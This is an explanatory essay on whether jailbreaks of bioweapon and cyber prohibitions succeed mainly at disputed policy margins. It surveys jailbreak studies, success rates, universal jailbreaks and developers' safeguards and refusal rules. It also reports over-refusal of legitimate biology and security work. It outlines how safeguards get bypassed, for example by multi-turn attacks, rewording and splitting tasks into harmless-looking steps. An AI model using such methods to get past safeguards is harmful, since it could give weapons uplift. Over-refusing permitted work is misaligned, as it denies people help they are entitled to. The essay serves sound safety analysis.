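# Do jailbreaks of agreed prohibitions, such as bioweapons assistance, succeed mainly where the line is disputed?

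## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer questions on almost any subject, including biology and chemistry. Their developers prohibit help with building biological or chemical weapons, and almost nobody objects to this prohibition, but the safeguards meant to enforce it sometimes fail. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at Cisco, a network-equipment company, had bypassed the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns of conversation and obtained information on biological weapons, with success rates as high as 88%.

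The worry behind the prohibition is uplift, meaning how much more able a person is to cause harm with the model than without it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out, from pre-release tests, that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

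When someone defeats such a safeguard, the cause may be the rule or its enforcement. Developers may have left undecided, or decided badly, which questions near the prohibition a model should answer. Or the rule may be clear, but its enforcement may fail under attack. Virologists, chemists, security specialists and policymakers can help improve the rule, while fixing weak enforcement is a job for engineers.

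### How developers keep a model from giving dangerous help

Refusal training comes first. Once a model can produce fluent text, its developer trains it further to decline forbidden requests and answer permitted ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) lists two common methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training, and constitutional AI, in which a written set of principles replaces much of that human feedback. Both methods make the model unlikely to give a dangerous answer, but neither removes the underlying knowledge, so the model can still produce one.

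Most large developers add classifiers. A classifier is a separate model, or a small probe reading the main model's internal activity, that judges whether an input or output is forbidden and can block it. In account monitoring, staff and software look for signs of misuse across conversations and close the accounts responsible. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes hundreds of users asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after a model upgrade. OpenAI banned accounts involved in those exchanges, but ChatGPT had already answered some of the questions. Experts who later read some of the conversations reportedly judged part of the information dangerously accurate.

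Developers combine these measures because each has known flaws, a strategy that *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. If one measure fails, another may still block the answer.

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that its developer's rules forbid. It may target the model's trained tendency to refuse, the classifiers, or both. A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works on most forbidden requests in a domain, although each study sets its own threshold for "most". Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests on which an attack obtains a response scored as real help. This rate depends heavily on the scoring. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that one family of attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase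 counted, and 2.7% when the answer had to be specific and convincing.

### The agreed core and the disputed margin

The agreed core consists of requests that informed people think a model should refuse to the general public, whatever the stated reason. One example is a request for complete working instructions for making a nerve agent and releasing it in a crowd, which no profession needs from a public chatbot. In *ClearHarm*, a test set from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) call requests that serve only offensive purposes "single-use" and say models should refuse them in any framing or context.

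A request near a prohibition falls in the disputed margin if informed people disagree about it or if the right answer depends on who is asking. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, and conceivably someone with a pathogen and bad intentions does too. Such knowledge is dual-use, meaning that the same information serves both legitimate and harmful ends. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the more general point that a system able to identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy.

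At the margin, a developer can err through over-refusal, where the model declines a request it should have answered, or under-refusal, where it answers one it should have declined, whether or not an attack was used. A system that has only the text of the viral-protein question will make one of these errors for some of the people who send it.

The border between core and margin is not perfectly sharp either. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a later FAR.AI project, two outside experts rated each of 180 technical requests on harm beyond ordinary dual-use concerns and judged whether someone could reword it in benign terms without changing its substance. The organisers revised requests that failed. The experts largely agreed, but they partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap more directly with industrial, educational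 and safety work.

### Three claims that can come apart

The thesis that jailbreaks succeed mainly where the line is disputed contains three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The concentration claim is that jailbreaks succeed mainly on requests at the disputed edge of a prohibition, and seldom on requests that people agree should be refused. Researchers can test this by sorting requests into the two groups and counting the successful jailbreaks in each.

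The causal claim is that jailbreaks succeed at the margin because the line there is unsettled. It treats them as line-drawing failures, which are harmful answers that a model gives because the rule was unsettled, vague or in the wrong place. A robustness failure is a harmful answer that a model gives although the rule was clear and the system would normally have applied it. Successful jailbreaks could cluster at the margin even if the causal claim were false, because requests on the two sides of a well-drawn line can share nearly all their vocabulary. A classifier could therefore make most of its mistakes near the line even if every expert agreed where it ran.

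The evidential claim is that successful jailbreaks are therefore poor evidence that preventing misuse is technically hard. On this account, when a model answers a question on which experts disagree, the answer reflects their disagreement rather than a technical difficulty. This inference is the weakest part of the thesis. A low success rate against agreed prohibitions may still be too high when the harm is a mass-casualty weapon, particularly since an attacker can try again. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance of success per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 independent attempts.

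### A rival view and a mixed one

The rival view is that jailbreaks make systems comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. On this view, the line is in the right place, but the attack defeats the safeguard that normally enforces it.

Timm and colleagues provide direct evidence for this. They tested 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 chosen by an experienced tester, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. Without an attack, every model classed almost every request as harmful and declined it, even in chemistry and explosives, the fields where the experts had partly disagreed. Universal jailbreaks worked on two of the four current flagship models. The random search alone found 63 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither the random search nor the tester's selection found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6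 Sol.

The models resisted jailbreaks better in biology than in the other fields. The random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four flagship models. This is only somewhat reassuring about the prohibition that people worry about most, because the automated scoring missed a third of the biology jailbreaks that human reviewers had confirmed in a validation sample.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied the internal activity of three small open models with seven or eight billion parameters each. They found one pattern that tracked whether a request was harmful and another that tracked whether the model was about to refuse. To check that the patterns had different effects, they artificially strengthened each one and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern made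 the model classify harmless requests as harmful, while strengthening the refusal pattern mostly produced more refusals.

Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal pattern and left the harmfulness pattern largely intact, which is close to a pure robustness failure. Persuasive rewording sometimes shifted the harmfulness pattern too, so that the model registered a forbidden request as innocent. Those cases shouldn't be counted as line-drawing failures without further argument, because a model can misread a request that a clear rule covers. Zhao and colleagues studied small open models without external classifiers in front of them, so their results don't settle how a layered commercial system fails.

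On the mixed view, many failures occur in the core, but the unsettled margin makes the core harder to defend, even where everyone agrees what it contains. Wybitul argues that after a model refuses an openly harmful request, the user may still obtain much of the same knowledge by asking questions that each look ordinary. A model that answers all such questions leaves a way around the prohibition, but one that refuses them all turns away the scientists who ask most of them.

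### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations about what tests and real use should show.

| | Line-drawing view | Rival view | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the core | Low, even under sustained attack | High wherever defences are thin, although the same system refuses when nobody attacks | Low for open requests, higher where an attacker can work through the margin |
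| Success rate at the margin | High, often without any need for an attack | An attack lifts it much as it lifts the rate in the core | High, and linked to the rate in the core |
| Differences between developers | Follow their written rules, and shrink on requests that all of them forbid | Follow engineering effort, and stay large on requests that all of them forbid | Follow both rules and engineering |
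| Cost to legitimate users | High at the margin, where fewer successes mean more over-refusals | Low, because few legitimate users make core requests | High unless developers can tell trusted users from others |

The gap between developers is probably the most telling of these. The rival view predicts it, and disagreement over rules can't easily explain it, since every model declines the requests without an attack. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that the cost of breaking frontier models varies by more than a hundredfold.

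The same result gives the evidential claim some support, for a reason unrelated to disputed lines. Timm and colleagues say that developers could prevent the weaknesses they found with publicly described defences that competitors already use. Such a failure shows that a company has not installed a known defence, but it is little evidence of whether the problem is hard. This support is limited because the tests left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which take more resources to run but can work against the best-defended systems.

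The effect on legitimate users is harder to interpret. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI's leadership has hesitated to have its models refuse biology questions on a large scale, because people in public health and drug development depend on the answers. Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Both reports fit the line-drawing view and the mixed view, on which protection in borderline cases hinders people with good reasons to ask.

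Wybitul thinks the burden is manageable. He estimates that even a crude system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would add friction to only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he cites a published classifier system that wrongly refuses around 0.5%. But an average over all users understates the effect on people who work with pathogens, who would bear almost all of the burden. To address this, he proposes a form of trusted access, in which a developer gives vetted users help that it refuses to the general public.

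### Why the mix of requests in a test matters

The share of successful jailbreaks that fall where the line is disputed is a misleading test of whether jailbreaks succeed mainly there, because it depends on which requests the researchers chose to include.

The mix of requests tested can greatly change the share of successes that fall at the margin. Suppose that an attack succeeds on 50% of marginal requests and 10% of core requests. A researcher who tries it on 80 marginal and 20 core requests will record 40 successes at the margin and 2 in the core, so 95% of the successes are at the margin. With 20 marginal and 80 core requests, the same attack on the same model yields 10 successes at the margin and 8 in the core, so the marginal share drops to 56%. The overall attack success rate also drops, from 42% to 18%.

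The ratio of marginal to core successes equals the ratio of the two groups' success rates times the ratio of their request counts. In the invented case, the ratio of success rates is always five to one, but the ratio of successes is either four times that or a quarter of it, depending on which requests the researcher chooses. Even an attack that worked equally well on both groups would have 80% of its successes at the margin in the set with 80 marginal requests. The relevant measure for the concentration claim is therefore the success rate within each group.

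Published test sets mix the groups. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-read a set of 160 prompts, each written to violate major providers' usage policies. Of the ten prompts under "Political Activities", they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy if answered, seven borderline and two plainly permissible. The set's makers had reported their highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 80%, in that category, and had presented it as a breach of an explicit prohibition.

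The models that those makers tested also answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 prompts with no attack at all. Answers that a model would have given anyway shouldn't count as jailbreak successes, so a fair comparison needs four figures: how often the model answers core requests and marginal requests, each with and without the attack.

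## How AI developers write the rules for biology and chemistry

Researchers need a statement of what developers forbid before they can sort requests into a core and a margin. Developers publish several, and a request permitted under one can be blocked under another. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a product. A safety framework sets out how capable a model can become before its developer must add safeguards. A classifier's rules list the content it should block.

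Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published material on all three, so a reader can trace its rules from the general prohibition to the block a user sees on screen.

### What users may not do

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits all users from developing or designing weapons. It bars them from using Claude to design, synthesise, produce, acquire, test or deploy biological or chemical weapons, their precursors or their means of delivery. A further clause covers work on the agents themselves, including design and testing. Users may not have Claude help "adjust or optimize" how deadly, contagious or virulent a biological or chemical agent is, how long it lasts in the environment, or how well it escapes detection or withstands medical countermeasures.

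Anthropic's clause on weapons states the agreed prohibition about as plainly as a policy can. It covers every stage of the work, from planning to deployment, and makes no exception for people with a good reason. Its least precise word is "precursors", the materials used to make a weapon. Many chemical precursors have ordinary industrial uses, and Anthropic does not list the ones it means.

The clause on agents is broader because it does not require a weapon. A laboratory that weakens a virus to make a live vaccine is adjusting its virulence. A chemist who wants a pesticide to last longer on a leaf is adjusting the environmental persistence of something that a strict reader could call a chemical agent. Anthropic almost certainly does not intend to forbid either. It states elsewhere in the policy that its prohibitions do not categorically exclude any industry, but someone still has to decide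 which adjustments the clause covers.

Anthropic has widened this part of the policy within the past year. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded the April 2026 wording in *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026). That version mentioned modifications to evade detection or medical countermeasures as part of developing a weapon. The current wording also covers work that makes a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent, whatever the researcher plans to do with it. Anthropic has therefore extended a rule that almost everyone accepts to experiments whose risks and benefits scientists have debated for years.

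The weapons section also lacks an exemption for research. Anthropic's section on computer systems expressly permits security research that the system's owner has authorised, but a vaccine developer must rely on a sensible reading of "adjust or optimize" or apply to a separate programme for vetted users.

Both weapons clauses cover what people do with Claude, so whether a question violates them depends on the person's purpose. A toxicology student and a poisoner could ask the same question about how a nerve agent affects the body, but only the poisoner would be planning a weapon. Anthropic therefore supplements the policy with safeguards that block some content in real time, and it tells users that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

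This means that Claude refuses some requests for help with work that Anthropic's policy allows, so a jailbreak can succeed without breaching the weapons clauses. It may still breach a separate rule, because Anthropic forbids users to bypass its guardrails without permission, whatever the subject. A vaccine researcher who jailbreaks Claude to get past a mistaken block has broken that rule, but may have obtained nothing that the weapons clauses forbid.

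What is allowed also depends on who the customer is, even under rules that Anthropic calls universal. The company reserves the right to tailor use restrictions in contracts with some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate, and the paragraph on these contracts names no prohibition that must stay in place. These contracts do not change the agreed core, because it concerns requests from the general public.

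### When a model needs stricter safeguards

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic compares new models with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the models' tests and risks, explains both thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background and adds that the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

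Anthropic most recently applied the thresholds to Claude Opus 5.5, which it treats as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The model's *System Card* (September 22, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

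The thresholds are based on how much uplift a model could give overall, so they don't determine whether it should answer a particular question. They still affect ordinary questions indirectly, because once Anthropic considers a model capable of helping with known weapons, it adds safeguards that also block some questions from people who have no interest in weapons.

"Meaningfully", "basic" and "functionally" all leave room for judgement, and Anthropic has already reworded the higher threshold. The earlier version covered help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The revised version requires that a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated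 threshold among the changes to its policy.

The wording may matter in practice. *Claude Fable 5*, an online copy of Anthropic's system card from June 2026, records the company's view that its new model did not cross CB-2. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. Such a model seems to come close to the earlier description, since a well-resourced group could presumably hire some experts. It does not meet the revised description as long as it cannot replace the best experts.

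This uncertainty supports the line-drawing view less than it might seem to, because Anthropic was unsure how capable its model was and how to define the threshold, not whether the public should get help with novel weapons.

### The written list behind the classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company turns written rules into classifiers that filter content automatically. The rules form a "constitution", a list of principles that define classes of allowed and disallowed content. (Anthropic uses the same word for a separate document describing the values it trains into Claude.) With Claude's help, the company generates many artificial prompts and answers for every class. It varies these by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, then trains the classifiers on the result. It also uses a fixed set of harmless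 questions from a contractor to teach the classifiers not to block too much.

The company illustrates the list with an example from chemistry, in which recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. The two requests have little in common beyond a word, and nobody would dispute how to treat either, so a classifier that confused them would be misapplying a clear rule.

The list also has to cover harder cases. If a principle disallows "dangerous" detail about toxins without defining how much detail is dangerous, the model that writes the training examples must still classify each one, and the classifier will learn from those decisions. Someone who later looks only at the finished classifier could easily mistake the result of a vague instruction for a technical fault.

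Anthropic described some of its harder decisions this summer. When it released Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, because it could not yet separate dangerous from harmless ones precisely enough and did not want to hold the model back from users in other fields. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) sets out how it then narrowed the block. The company divides content into four bands:

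- clearly harmful content, which it blocks;
- dual-use content, which it also blocks;
- a safety margin of content that is very likely benign, some of which it blocks out of caution;
- clearly benign content, which it allows.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its own tests, the update reduced blocked biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic expects far fewer blocks when users ask about symptoms, laboratory results or biology they are studying. It still counts virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use, and says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

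When this system blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological capability and so, Anthropic argues, can give a malicious user less help. Opus 5 can still be harmful, because Anthropic treats it as having CB-1 capabilities too. A researcher who tests Fable 5 therefore needs to record which model produced an answer before counting it as a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards.

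Within the dual-use band, whether a request is allowed depends mostly on its subject. Anthropic gives two reasons for caution about such subjects. The first is that beneficial research can require dangerous steps. For example, makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. The second is that sophisticated attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. A rule that gave much weight to a user's stated purpose would help anyone willing to lie about it. Anthropic's tests suggest that Mythos 5.1 would judge such claims poorly, since it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

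The width of the band also depends on whom Anthropic wants to stop. A safeguard aimed at novices could concentrate on practical help with known weapons. Anthropic also worries about state programmes, and cites the US intelligence community's assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. These programmes employ people who could use advanced molecular design. Two experts who agree about which weapons are unacceptable could still draw the line in different places because they expect different attackers.

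The significance of a successful jailbreak depends on which band the content comes from. If an attack on Fable 5 obtains content from the safety margin, it has defeated a safeguard but produced nothing that Anthropic considers dangerous. If it obtains dual-use content, the harm depends largely on who receives it. Only a jailbreak that obtains content from the clearly harmful band breaks the agreed prohibition. What the model blocks also changes over time, so a student who needed a jailbreak to get an answer about cell biology at the model's launch may not need one now.

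### One model with two sets of safeguards

For some disputed requests, Anthropic's rules depend on who the user is. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted people and organisations, and Anthropic relaxes some of its biology restrictions through the Life Sciences Verification Program. A vetted virologist and an unvetted user can therefore ask the same question and get different answers that both follow Anthropic's rules.

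SecureBio, an outside evaluator, sorts biology topics into similar tiers in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). It thinks everyone should benefit from the lowest tier, and that verified researchers should be able to discuss the potentially risky topics in the middle tier with a model. It wants the narrow top tier restricted.

Trusted access, which gives vetted users information that is withheld from the public, can remove some disagreements without settling what the public should see. Two biologists may disagree about whether a public chatbot should explain a technique but agree that a vaccine laboratory should have the explanation. Trusted access doesn't affect agreed prohibitions, such as the ban on helping with bioweapons.

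### What the companies have in common

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* in 2025. The taxonomy covers safeguards against the deliberate misuse of AI to cause large-scale biological harm. It sorts them by function and lists the limits of each.

| Function | What developers can do | Difficulties in biology |
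|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Remove dangerous material from the training data, or try to make a trained model forget it | The same knowledge supports vaccine work, and a model may infer missing facts from what remains |
| Behavioural alignment | Train the model to refuse harmful requests | The knowledge stays in the model, and jailbreaks can get round the training |
| Detection and intervention | Screen inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns | Filters can block legitimate scientific questions and miss harmful projects whose separate steps look benign |
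| Access control | Release models in stages, exclude certain locations, or verify users | Verification adds friction, raises privacy concerns and can fail against stolen identities |
| Supporting ecosystem | Help others defend themselves, for example companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA | Screening depends on complete databases, and not every company does it |

The Forum also distinguishes changes to the model itself, safeguards in the product around it, and measures that society takes outside it. These outside measures can reduce harm even after a jailbreak succeeds. If a screening company rejects an order for dangerous DNA, for example, the attacker has the model's answer but still lacks the material.

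The companies agree most on the basic techniques. In July 2025 every Forum member's safety framework mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs, but only some mentioned specially trained classifiers or filtering of training data. The Forum still listed user verification as experimental or proposed, whereas Anthropic now runs a verification programme for life scientists. According to the Forum's summary, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes training for harmlessness, unlearning or data filtering, adversarial training (which trains a model on examples designed to make it fail) and monitoring of inputs and outputs.

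None of this settles which biology questions a model should answer. The Forum notes that members' frameworks do not specify which techniques suit biological risks. Its clearest examples of requests to refuse, which mostly fall under the agreed prohibitions, are for information on building bioweapons, acquiring dangerous pathogens and bypassing biosecurity protocols. It also suggests that developers might use classifiers to screen for "concerning dual-use research", but does not say what makes research concerning. It gives virology as an example of a potentially harmful domain whose dangerous knowledge a developer might try to remove from a model. A company could block very little virology, or nearly all of it, and still follow every suggestion in the taxonomy.

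Unsettled definitions also weaken the Forum's case for defence-in-depth, which depends on the layers failing independently. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of those requests will get past all three. But if a developer wrongly classes a dangerous type of request as harmless and trains all three layers on that classification, each layer will let those requests through, as it was trained to do. Extra layers therefore protect against robustness failures better than against line-drawing failures, unless developers give the layers different definitions or have people review suspicious accounts.

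A developer can class a request as dangerous without refusing it openly. The Forum notes that outright refusals may prompt malicious users to vary their attacks and make misuse less visible, and it discusses monitoring as a possible substitute. A test that counts refusals can therefore miss cases where the developer recognised a request as suspicious, let the model give a harmless answer, and started to monitor the account.

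### A question about immunity under each set of rules

Someone who asks how a pathogen evades the immune system may want a textbook account of the general mechanisms, research detail on how a particular dangerous virus does it, or help changing a virus to make it better at evasion.

The textbook question is acceptable under Anthropic's usage policy, because a person who wants to understand immunity is not using Claude to develop anything. Fable 5 would probably have blocked the question at launch, when the classifier stopped almost all biology. Since the August update, it should usually answer, because Anthropic meant to restore this kind of educational use. The update only narrowed the safety margin, and nobody at Anthropic had argued that textbook immunology was dangerous.

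The rules treat the research question differently. The usage policy permits it for someone developing a treatment and forbids it for someone designing a weapon. The classifier has no information about the person's purpose, so Fable 5 should treat the question as virology and pass it to Opus 5. A vetted scientist with access to the more capable Mythos 5.1 may get an answer from it. The Forum's taxonomy lists several ways to restrict the answer, including filtering, monitoring and access control, but no rule for deciding whether to restrict it. The level of detail would presumably matter too, since a review of known mechanisms is less useful to an attacker than a list of specific changes, but Anthropic's August account puts all of virology in the dual-use band.

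Help with changing the virus comes close to the explicit prohibition on increasing resistance to medical countermeasures. A change that defeats vaccination falls under this clause because a vaccine is a medical countermeasure. Immunity from an earlier infection is not obviously one, but a virus that escapes it may also spread more easily, which the clause covers separately. The classifier should block the request whether Anthropic places it in the harmful or the dual-use band. Some scientists study such changes to predict which variants will appear next and to prepare vaccines for them. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether a vetted laboratory should get this help, but far fewer would want the public to have it.

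CB-1 and CB-2 apply to whole models, so they do not sort any of these requests.

### Where the rules differ and where the text runs out

Anthropic's documents are consistent on biological and chemical weapons. The usage policy forbids work on them at every stage, the classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful content, and the CB thresholds exist because the company does not want its models to help produce such weapons. The documents differ on dual-use research. What the usage policy allows depends on what the person is doing, what the public classifier blocks depends largely on the subject, and what the access programme permits depends on who the person is. Jailbreaks that obtain research-level virology from Fable 5 can therefore get around one of Anthropic's rules while giving a legitimate scientist something that another rule allows.

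There is good evidence that AI companies share a prohibition, but weaker evidence that they draw the line in the same place. The Forum found refusal training in every member's framework, and the requests it suggests refusing resemble those covered by Anthropic's weapons rules. But two companies can train their models by the same method on different examples, and one may teach its model to refuse questions that the other wants answered. OpenAI has its own biological capability levels, called High and Critical, and has set out content categories in its system cards since the release of ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Google DeepMind also has its own framework. Common techniques do not establish that these companies classify the research question about immunity as Anthropic does. Establishing that would require comparing their content categories one by one and then checking how the deployed models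 apply them.

Anthropic gives the least detail about the border between harmful and dual-use content. It names the two bands and gives examples of dual-use subjects, but its August announcement does not reproduce the rewritten constitution. An outsider who jailbreaks Fable 5 into discussing how a pathogen could change may therefore be unable to tell whether the answer counts as harmful or dual-use. Outsiders cannot find the border from Fable 5's refusals either, because Anthropic blocks both bands for the public. There is no such uncertainty about complete instructions for making and using a known weapon, which Anthropic forbids without qualification.

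## How developers divide permitted from refused security help

The ban on biological weapons covers something that no member of the public has a legitimate reason to want. Computer security has few such things. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Exploits are written both by criminals, to break into systems, and by penetration testers, whom owners hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses.

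OpenAI's research shows the overlap. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), the company's researchers used a model trained for security work to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has released fixes for many of the browser flaws. A criminal with the same results could have attacked the software's users.

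Agreement that a model should refuse therefore covers only a small part of security work, and refusing too much leaves flaws unfixed. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models tend to refuse authorised defensive tasks when the wording resembles that of an attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models this summer.

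### Irregular's proposed refusal policy

Irregular, a security company, has published two proposals for deciding which requests a model should refuse. It also tests models for AI companies. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for instance, describes Irregular's work with OpenAI to measure the offensive skills of OpenAI's flagship model. Irregular therefore knows the problem first-hand, but it works with companies whose policies it hopes to shape.

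The earlier proposal, Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, dates from 2024. It starts from the premise that any policy will block some legitimate users and help some malicious ones, so a developer has to weigh the two errors against each other. Irregular suggests considering four factors:

- how likely the request is to serve harm (encrypting much of a file system in a non-standard way usually suggests ransomware, which locks a victim's files for payment);
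- how much expertise the answer contains, since undergraduate-level techniques are easy to find elsewhere;
- the user's history, because a new user who immediately wants advanced exploits is more worrying than a long-standing one with a record of defensive research;
- timing, because an exploit for a newly announced flaw is more dangerous than one for a flaw that most owners have repaired.

The developer can then allow the request, allow it and monitor the user, allow it after verification, refuse it and monitor the user, or simply refuse it. Irregular recommends verification for dual-use techniques above some level of complexity. Most people who need expert techniques work for known organisations, which can pass an identity check.

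Ambiguous requests are harder because users can disguise them, either by claiming to test their own system or by splitting a harmful task into steps that each look ordinary. Irregular's later proposal deals with false claims by ignoring stated purposes. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three leading models refused one request but carried out another that asked for identical actions with a different introduction.

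The researchers built their framework by having experts write harmless, dual-use and malicious requests and label them by technical substance alone. They then looked for pairs of requests that seemed alike but deserved different answers, and revised the labels until they distinguished the requests in each pair, which left five properties.

| Property | What the expert judges | Scale |
|---|---|---|
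| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would perform | From almost none to nearly all |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be if the user were an attacker | From negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would supply | From non-expert to more than ten years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve someone's security | From negligible to essential |
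| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | From almost never to routinely |

A request to review a private codebase can move up the contribution scale one step at a time. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and looking for common security flaws contributes a little. If the model also writes exploits for those flaws, it does the main technical work, and if it then finds targets and runs the exploits against them, it does nearly everything. When one answer could serve several attacks, Linder and colleagues rate it by the highest contribution it could reasonably make to any of them.

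The other properties can distinguish requests that ordinary attack classifications treat alike. Linder and colleagues compare two nearly identical requests for help making software start automatically, one on Windows and one on a brand of network equipment. Help with either would contribute meaningfully to an attack. But administrators often need to set this up on Windows, and antivirus software there would probably catch abuse, so the experts rated the risk low. They rated the network equipment request as riskier, more specialised and less common in legitimate work.

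Each developer sets its own rules for turning the ratings into a decision. Under the strictest sample policy, the model answers only if the offensive risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. Other sample policies use all five properties. Linder and colleagues don't say which policy is best, because that depends on how much risk an organisation will accept. Two companies could therefore rate a request identically but respond differently.

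The experts differed only slightly over how much a response would contribute to an attack. But Linder and colleagues call the ratings of how often a request comes up in legitimate work highly subjective, because each expert relied on the workplaces they knew. The researchers recommend combining several experts' labels and, for frequency, using data on real requests instead.

The framework has two larger gaps. It rates each request separately, so an attacker can divide a task into harmless-looking parts. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, a largely AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a case where such parts added up to a serious attack. They also acknowledge that jailbreaks could undermine the labelling, and leave that problem to methods for making safeguards robust, which would be needed even if the line were drawn perfectly.

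### What the public and vetted users can get

OpenAI and Anthropic both combine limits on content with checks on users. In February, OpenAI announced its first such programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April it was relying less on restricting what its models do and more on verifying who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In August it split Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers called Blue and Red.

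Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports OpenAI's test of the tiers on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests with its public safeguards and 2% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and offered through Daybreak Red, completed 95%.

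Blue removes the screening around the model, but GPT-5.6 Sol can still refuse some highly dual-use requests there, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. The results for the public version and Blue are close, so an attacker who defeated only the outer screening would have gained little on this set. The jump to 95% is harder to interpret, because OpenAI trained the specialised model to be more capable as well as to refuse less often.

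In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the rating means that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a human directing each step. OpenAI decided to refuse advanced cyber requests in the public version and to give the fullest capabilities only to a small group of testers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public model could review code for security but not create exploits. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also flag legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

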